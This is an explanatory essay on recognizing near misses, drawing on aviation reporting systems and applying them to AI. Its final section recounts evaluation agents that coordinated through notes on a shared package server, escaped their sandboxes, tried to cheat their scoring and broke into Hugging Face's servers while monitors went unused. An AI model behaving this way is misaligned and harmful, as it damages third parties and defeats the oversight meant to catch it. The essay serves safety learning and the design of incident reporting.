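# Would an AI near miss be recognized when it happened?

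## What a near miss is and what recognizing one takes

A near miss, also called a close call, near hit or near accident, is an event that could have led to a specified bad outcome but did not. For example, two airliners pass within a few hundred feet of each other, or a pharmacist queries a prescription and finds that the doctor wrote ten times the right dose. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and medicine have built systems to collect reports of near misses, because the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much from them alone. The US National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), which compares such systems across industries, adds that near misses are easier to investigate, because the equipment usually survives and the people involved are more willing to talk. After a crash or an explosion, the damage may make it impossible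 to reconstruct what happened, witnesses may be unavailable, and fear of lawsuits makes companies selective about what they share.

A near miss is useful only if someone recognizes it as one, and with artificial intelligence it is far from obvious that anyone would.

### Six terms at one road junction

In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), William Corcoran, a nuclear-safety consultant, illustrates the near miss with a driver who runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nobody. The example can be extended to illustrate the rest of the vocabulary.

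Suppose an overgrown tree hides a traffic light from drivers coming from the north. The tree is a hazard, a standing condition that could contribute to harm, whether or not anyone drives past it today. One night a driver misses the red light and crosses an empty junction. This is a precursor, an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. The rest of the path requires somebody to be in the way. At rush hour another driver misses the red light, and a cyclist clears the front of the car by half a second, which makes the event a near miss. A week later a car clips a bicycle and buckles its back wheel, but the rider is unhurt. This is an incident, because the damage to the wheel counts as harm. An accident is the unplanned event that brings about the bad outcome under discussion. If that outcome is a death, an accident happens when a car kills a cyclist.

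The sixth term, "warning shot", describes an event by what it led people to believe, while the other five describe what happened at the junction or could have happened there. A warning shot is an event that persuades people, beyond those already worried, that a larger danger is real. Suppose a shopkeeper's camera filmed the buckled wheel, and the film convinced a council that had ignored letters about the tree for years. The collision would then be a warning shot. If the film had affected only the people who wrote the letters, the collision would not have been a warning shot, however alarming the film was.

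Sources use these terms differently, and they differ most on "incident". ISO 45001, the international standard for workplace safety, defines an incident as any work-related occurrence that could or does cause injury or ill health. According to the workplace-safety encyclopedia OSHwiki, this makes both near misses and accidents incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" only for events in which harm occurred and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that most policy documents on AI also tie incidents to realized harm. The buckled wheel was an incident in this sense, and the half-second escape was not.

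The border between a precursor and a near miss is a matter of degree. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression, one event short of an accident, and hence as a particularly severe precursor. Corcoran puts the relation in a kind of shorthand:

accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors

At the junction, the exacerbating factor is the cyclist being half a second slower. A mitigating factor might be a driver braking in time. Engineers often call such a factor a barrier, meaning any device, rule or person that stops a sequence of failures from reaching the bad outcome. For a near miss, the shorthand simplifies to "accident = near miss ± not much". Nobody can add these quantities up, but the notation is useful because anyone who calls an event a near miss then has to say what the "not much"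 was.

### Why "near" is open to dispute

Calling the rush-hour event a near miss means claiming that a collision would have happened if conditions had been slightly different, for example if the timing had changed by half a second. A camera can record everything about the event except that collision. People can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about whether the event was a near miss, because they disagree about which differences are slight.

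Corcoran mentions a steam pipe that broke in the mid-1990s at Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, injuring nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. For Corcoran this could count as a near miss, since a lunch break is not a robust defence against steam. But two engineers could agree on when the pipe broke and where the workers were, and still disagree about whether it was a near miss. The first might argue that an hour earlier the steam would have burned the whole crew. The second might have found from the work schedule that people were near the pipe for only twenty minutes a day, so a break at most hours would have hurt nobody. Or the second might have found that the pressure in the pipe peaked only during a procedure for which the plant always cleared the room. In that case the empty room was a barrier, and it would have been empty next time too.

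Counting the cyclists at the junction, or the hours worked beside the pipe, would settle a good part of such a disagreement. But if people have no idea how the accident might unfold, more facts cannot easily supply one. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, relief valves of the kind involved had already stuck open. Corcoran writes that few reactor engineers at the time would have believed that operators could fail to recognize the symptoms, or that they would cut the flow of cooling water when the reactor was short of it. To engineers who ruled out such mistakes, a stuck valve was a nuisance, far from a meltdown. Engineers later reclassified the earlier valve failures as precursors because their view of what operators might do had changed.

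Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, however carefully they are defined. The National Academy of Engineering calls precursors "inherently ambiguous" because each one is evidence of both risk (something went wrong) and safety (no accident followed). The cyclist's escape supports the resident who says the junction is deadly, but it also gives a little support to the council officer who points out that nobody has died there.

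### Near to which outcome

A near miss is always relative to an outcome, so a sentence that calls an event a near miss is incomplete unless it names the outcome. The collision that buckled the wheel was an accident if the outcome is damage to a bicycle, but a near miss if the outcome is the cyclist's death. ABS, the American society that sets safety standards for ships, allows for this by treating an event as a near miss if it had some consequences but could reasonably have had much worse ones.

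A near miss can itself be terrible. When the submarine USS Squalus sank in 1939, rescuers saved about half of the crew, so it was a near miss relative to the loss of everyone aboard. In 1963 the USS Thresher, whose hull also failed, sank with its entire crew. Corcoran treats the first sinking as a precursor of the second.

Examining the best-known AI case of 2026 in the same way requires a few terms. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A transcript is the stored record of a model's reasoning, messages and actions in one run,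 and investigators use it roughly as they would use a flight recorder after a crash.

Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend. One type is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI describes a program trained on a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Fortune (2026) notes that reward hacking is not the worst form of misalignment, and that some researchers worry more about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another.

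In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their hacking skills got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The intrusion harmed the company, so it was an incident. To show that it was also a near miss for something far worse, one would have to name the worse outcome, such as agents that nobody could shut down or the destruction of data on which thousands of other firms depend, and then show how few further steps would have led there. People who agree about the harm to Hugging Face may still disagree about how close the intrusion came to such an outcome, and the number of servers affected doesn't settle that.

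OpenAI has called the event a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. By the definition above, OpenAI can say whether it was one for the company. Calling it one for the world is a prediction about what other people will come to believe, which the server logs can't confirm.

### The five steps of recognition

Researchers have divided the handling of near misses into stages in several ways. The National Academy of Engineering lists four tasks for a precursor programme, from imagining possible threats in advance to carrying out corrections. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes seven processes. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) describes a seven-stage framework based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. Five steps are enough to consider whether anyone would recognize a near miss. Somebody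 has to notice the event, place it in a category that prompts attention, attribute it to a cause, judge that it came close, and act.

Near misses are hard to notice because, unlike accidents, they leave no loss to draw people's attention. ABS therefore asks how anyone observes "something that almost happened". The driver who crossed the empty junction at night may never learn that the light was red. AI developers rely heavily on automated monitors, which have gaps even when something has plainly broken. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also find no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

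Someone who notices an event still has to classify it, and the classification determines who hears about it. Tamuz describes two aircraft that nearly collided over La Guardia Airport in New York. The controllers knew about it but did not report it because it technically did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. Tamuz says organizations "define away" danger in this way. But a looser definition lets in so many trivial reports that the serious ones get lost. The National Academy of Engineering also warns that for a new or immature technology, it may be impossible to say precisely in advance which events people should report. That warning applies directly to AI.

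The third step, attribution, means establishing who or what caused the event. If the police blame the rush-hour escape on a careless driver, the tree stays where it is. Categories can hinder this step too. Tamuz reports that when two aircraft came too close together, air traffic centres recorded either an "operational error" by a controller or a "pilot deviation", depending on whom they held accountable. The two categories went into separate databases, which made it harder for analysts to find causes common to both. Even after a grave outcome, people may not find the cause in time. In January 2002 a woman died in an operating room at St. Raphael Hospital in Connecticut after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later a second woman died in the same room in the same way.

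Judging how close an event came to being worse is a separate task from finding its cause, and investigators can do one well while neglecting the other. In Corcoran's scheme, they judge closeness by asking what kept the consequences from being worse. By his account, the Squalus inquiry did not pursue this question far enough. It did not lead to advice that commanders should test submarines in water deep enough for the test but shallow enough that the unflooded compartments would not collapse if the boat sank.

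Then somebody in a position to prevent the next event has to act. In one hospital that Tamuz and colleagues studied, pharmacists recorded the prescribing errors they had caught by telephoning the doctors, but the records never reached the junior doctors who made the errors or the people who trained them. About a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and for a while the staff misread the signals. They halted the sequence, documented it and learned from it, completing all five steps within their own plant. But as the National Academy of Engineering recounts, nobody shared the lesson outside the plant, so the staff at Three Mile Island could not learn from it.

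### How the losses compound

Because each step needs the one before it, the chance of getting through all five is a product:

P(recognition) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If every step succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time. If every step succeeds seven times in ten, the chain succeeds about 17% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how an organization that is fairly good at every step can still miss most of its near misses.

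Because the probabilities multiply, one bad step limits the whole chain. With four steps at 99% and one at 20%, the chain succeeds about 19% of the time, and perfecting the four good steps would raise that only to 20%. When all five steps are mediocre, perfecting one of them helps only modestly. If each step is at 70%, for example, making monitoring flawless raises the total from 17% to 24%.

Real organizations don't follow the formula in strict order. Tamuz points out that the processes often run in loops. After a crash, for example, analysts of aviation reports search their files for earlier events that resembled it. A near miss that failed at the second step may therefore pass it later, after the accident has happened.

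More hopefully, near misses repeat. Corcoran's rule of thumb, which he describes as anecdotal, is that events become about ten times more common with each step down in severity. If ten near misses precede an accident, and each has the 17% chance of recognition, the chance that somebody recognizes at least one is about 84%. But that calculation assumes that failures to recognize near misses are independent. The failures at La Guardia would not have been, because a definition that excludes one kind of near collision excludes every instance of it.

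## How aviation learned to record its near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, but narrowly missed the ground and landed. That crew reported the incident and their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

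### A warning that stayed inside one airline

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, wrote the accident report that FAA (2022) reproduces. The report criticizes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety and runs air traffic control.

The trouble was that the captain and the controller understood the phrase "cleared for the approach" differently. The controller used it when Flight 514 was still 44 nautical miles from the airport, and did not add a minimum altitude. The captain took it to mean that nothing stood in the way and that the plane could descend to 1,800 feet. The controller expected the crew to navigate for themselves and keep to the altitudes on their chart. The chart's map view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet between Front Royal and a point called Round Hill, but its side view left Round Hill out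 and showed 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum but decided that it did not apply because the plane was not on that exact stretch.

NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) names the other airline as United. The United captain had seen the same 1,800 feet on the same side view and descended too early. After landing, the crew went over the approach and realized that they had reached 1,800 feet before Round Hill. They could report this safely because United had started a programme that January that let pilots describe safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

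United took the report seriously. Its representative contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would give the clearance closer to the airport, at about 30 nautical miles, and would watch the flight on radar when they had time. The airline also went over the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them "on their own". Asking other pilots was a weak test, because studying one chart on the ground is easier than reading it in flight after expecting a different approach.

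The FAA had heard complaints about its approach clearances for years. The US Air Force raised the matter in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled the following June. The FAA had the general complaint and United had an incident that confirmed it, but nobody connected the two. The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

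### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. In spring 1975 it announced a confidential, non-punitive programme, which the main aviation organizations opposed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The FAA also disciplined pilots, and Eisenbraun quotes a magazine writer who remarked that citizens were usually "reluctant to work with the cops who might punish them".

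The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to discipline pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the legal protection, while NASA runs it and receives the reports.

Anyone who works in aviation or flies for pleasure can file a report. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general-aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Many of the events are minor. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes flying through the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to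 stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could easily happen again in more crowded airspace.

Eisenbraun describes how NASA handled reports in the system's early years. Staff first checked whether a report concerned a crime or an accident. Only those reports left NASA with the reporter's name attached, and they went to the Justice Department or the NTSB. Staff also looked for urgent dangers, but not for broken rules. For about 16% of reports, an analyst then had to telephone the reporter for more detail. The reporter's name was on a detachable strip, which NASA sent back as proof of filing. The analyst deleted anything else that could identify the reporter, with a target of 72 hours for the whole job, and NASA destroyed the original form after 45 days. After that, NASA had no name to give the FAA, even if asked.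 By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality.

Reporters also received legal protection, which was broad at first. If one person filed within five days, the FAA waived discipline against everyone involved in the incident, including those who had not filed. The waiver did not cover crimes or accidents. In cases of reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could still act on evidence it had obtained elsewhere. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency thought it hindered enforcement. Pilots' organizations were furious, and Bond settled for a compromise. Federal rules still forbid the FAA to use ASRS reports in enforcement actions. Accascina describes today's protection as limited immunity for an inadvertent violation, available to those who file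 promptly.

When reports point to a hazard that someone could remove, NASA sends an alert to the organization responsible. One early alert prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts and received more than 2.3 million reports, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It publishes a selection of the rest, without names, in a public database and a monthly newsletter. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with 2,568 in March 1996.

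NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and that it passes information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. If ASRS had existed in October 1974, it might well have carried the United crew's report to TWA, but it could not have made the FAA change its procedures.

### 15,214 close encounters near Reagan National

Half a century after Flight 514, aviation was recording a very large number of close encounters. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

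The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that ran along the river and beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter above the east bank, at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The gap would be smaller farther out over the water.

After the collision, the NTSB obtained counts of earlier encounters from ASIAS, an FAA-supported programme that pools safety data from airlines, radar and other sources. The counts cover 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

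| Horizontal distance less than | Vertical distance less than | Airplane–helicopter encounters | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile (about 6,076 ft) | 400 ft | 15,214 | 390.1 |
| 600 ft | 400 ft | 210 | 5.4 |
| 1,500 ft | 200 ft | 85 | 2.2 |

The largest figure, which the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced in March 2025, was 15,214 encounters (FlightGlobal, 2025), most of which were probably not near misses. A nautical mile is a long way for a helicopter pilot who can see the airliner and has agreed to keep clear of it, though the radar data do not show which pilots had done so. The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss, but even their threshold is looser than the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, which requires a distance of under 500 feet or a crew's report that a collision hazard existed. A separate analysis of radar data that used the 500-foot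 threshold found 348 such encounters between airplanes and helicopters on two of the river routes from January 2018 to February 2025.

Another measure made Reagan National look safer than average, but it had no data from the final part of the descent, where the danger was greatest. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can order the pilots to climb or descend. Near the airport, it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which put the airport 114th out of 257. The system withholds these orders from a descending plane below 900 feet because there would be too many false alarms. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

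The rest of the evidence lay with different organizations:

- The FAA's air traffic branch had the radar data, but did not routinely add up the encounters. One of its automated systems flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, and the NTSB found that they had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule.
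- PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and some pooled data, but could not see the FAA's proximity data.
- The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Its near-miss database held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. Yet in a sample of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 had exceeded the height limit at least once.
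- ASRS held 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, going back to 1988. In the latest, from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing over a helicopter about 300 feet below, with no warning from the controllers, and asked for better separation from the river traffic.

Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off an alarm in another aircraft's cockpit. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it found out. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that even after the accident, estimates of close encounters conflicted because there was no standard definition.

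After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Senior FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground and are not part of the specification for that kind of chart. A definition kept the warning off the chart, much as the near collision at La Guardia went unreported because it did not fit a definition.

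The controllers completed the first four of the five steps of recognition but failed at the last, because they could not move the route themselves. The FAA could have moved it, but the NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had carried out the annual reviews of the helicopter chart that its own rules required. Some FAA staff also feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring.

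In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, then the agency's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report. In one, it asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of these encounters. In another, it asked the FAA to tell the parties promptly when they have been in one. The FAA had removed the relevant stretch of Route 4 from its charts by mid-March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and more than a decade after controllers had first suggested it.

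### What AI would need to copy

The NTSB could reconstruct the danger at Reagan National because the distance between two aircraft can be measured. People may argue about the right threshold, as they did there, but they can apply any threshold to old radar data and count again. AI developers have no comparable measure. They can record which barriers an agent got past and which one stopped it, but they cannot measure how close it came to causing a disaster.

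A near collision also has independent witnesses in the two crews and the controller, and radar records it. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's sandbox, the developer may hold the only transcript. Outsiders become witnesses if the agent gets out and reaches their systems, as at Hugging Face, but by then it may already have harmed them.

Pilots, controllers and regulators also agree on the accidents they are trying to prevent, such as a collision between an airliner and a helicopter. In AI, there is similar agreement about familiar harms, such as an agent deleting a company's files or breaking into its servers. There is much less agreement about the loss of control over an AI system. Researchers disagree about what the path to disaster would look like, and even about whether there is one.

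A safe channel for reports should be the easiest of the four conditions to copy, since it depends on institutions and not on the technology. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed copying it for AI in 2023. Shrishak argued that existing catalogues of AI incidents mostly record harm after it has happened, because they rely on media reports. Shrishak wanted developers and companies that deploy AI to have incentives to share near misses as well, and suggested aviation's "voluntary, confidential, and non-punitive" approach as a possible guide. NASA lists those three principles for ASRS and adds a fourth, independence. The FAA's own 1975 programme promised the first three but failed because it was not independent.

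In a CircleID article, Accascina finds the same gap in a 2026 proposal from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), AI developers and deployers would report failures, mainly security incidents, to a system built around the participating organizations. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina supports the idea but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no enforcement powers or commercial interest. Members might therefore withhold a lesson from everyone else because it would embarrass a company. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default.

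Legal protection may be harder to arrange than a neutral host. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on the article, argues that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to win support for offering AI companies the same protection after the summer's disclosures of agents escaping containment. But aviation's immunity originally excluded accidents and crimes. An AI version with the same exclusions could protect a report about an agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed, without excusing a company whose agent broke into someone else's servers. Wei and Heim, who call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator, find that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability because the two goals require conflicting design choices. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems. Aviation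 has separate systems, with controllers required to report certain losses of separation and also able to file voluntary reports. A confidential channel could similarly supplement the few mandatory reporting rules for AI.

A regulator's promise of immunity would still protect an AI engineer less than it protects a pilot. The FAA can offer pilots immunity from the penalties they fear because it imposes those penalties. AI engineers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, and are more likely to fear their employer or a lawsuit over confidential information. Protecting them would take employment law or binding promises from the companies.

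Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without waiting for a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. Flores asks what SAFE could offer in place of that leverage. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. That would be worth having, but it does not answer the objection, because the system would contain only the events that developers had noticed and chosen to send, however well it protected those who used it.

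## What OpenAI noticed before its agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to the same message board. On 5 July, after a server crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its tests on 7 July. On 11 July, the agents were running commands inside Hugging Face.

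Nearly all the evidence about these signals comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, but their remit did not cover the company's own response.

### Notes on a package server

The events all involved Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog that downloads software packages and stores them for others to use. OpenAI ran its own copy because its agents often needed to install packages, and it did not want their sandboxes to contact the public internet directly. The agents could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Many agents shared one login, so a file that one agent left on the server was visible to others.

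On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had mistakenly set it an impossible task. The agent tried to get the documents through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents the login, so there was no intrusion for a security tool to detect.

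By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly using information from the message board. On the same day, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents in an unrelated job found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in.

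Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of disallowed internet access. This is the earliest signal that any person is known to have seen. OpenAI has not said which team saw it, what the team made of the activity or whom it told. The notes continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read the messages earlier models had left. Agents running an internal research model trained in this period carried out most of the break-in.

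OpenAI now dates the start of the trouble earlier than it first did. In Willison's timeline of the talk, it starts with the spreadsheet task on 8 May. The technical report, published three weeks after the talk, lists a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April.

### The alert of 27 June

The next signal came from an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text, known as a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do.

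Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox for another way to get a passing score.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for machines that will respond. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The responders' findings also broadly describe what went wrong in the July break-in, two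 weeks later.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. My best guess would be the obvious one, that the evaluation seemed to explain the alert.

OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so an alert about hacking was hard to interpret, like an alarm during a fire drill. But the alert showed that the agents had gone beyond their assignment, and the fact that they were being evaluated did not explain this. Their task was to attack particular target programs, and neither the package server nor the surrounding network was among them.

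It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios reports that they "determined" it. The difference matters because people who only advise may assume that someone else is deciding. 27 June was a Saturday, and the next two alerts came on Sundays. Fewer senior people are likely to be at work on weekends, although OpenAI does not mention this as a factor.

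The run continued, and the agents kept control of the server for another week. On 29 June they began running their own code on it.

### The repair of 5 July

The agents lost control of the server because they overloaded it. Late on 4 July their traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Responders investigated and found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories, and unauthorized scripts that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator-level control, and they traced the access to the agents.

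OpenAI responded well by the standards of ordinary computer security. It took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July it had brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the route that the agents had used to gain control and told JFrog about the flaw. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server initially supported that belief. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

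Rebuilding the server had wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI admits that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response. The on-call responders had known about the board eight days earlier, and the team in May had known for more than a month.

With that knowledge, the leaders might have realized that wiping and rebuilding the compromised server would not change what OpenAI's research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and internet access were available, and training had reinforced serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that this behavior had risen sharply during the run. About a day after the restart, agents running the model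 found a new place on the rebuilt server to leave each other notes.

### From the restart to the break-in

The best account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents after the restart, each meant to work alone. Late on 8 July, one agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were running the internal research model,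 and most or all of the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already publicly released.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

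On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for the attack. On 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July an agent extracted internal secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They copied private data and source code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

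Many of the agents recorded what they were doing in plain English. One wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Anyone reading these transcripts at the time would have understood that something was badly wrong. OpenAI used automated monitors that read models' reasoning, known as chain-of-thought monitors, on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

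The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. This was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not discover it for another eight days.

### Two investigations of one break-in

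Hugging Face found the intruders first, with an AI-assisted system that looks for anomalies in its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and ran it on its own machines. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

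Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were using. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both explanations imply that a person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test.

The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did so "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", according to the technical report quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with software built for security research. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found agents from a security evaluation in control of one of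 its own servers. The resemblance is striking in hindsight, but many other organizations use AI agents for security research, so the description did not point specifically to OpenAI.

One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools detected unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, though this activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Over about the next five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, when nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face.

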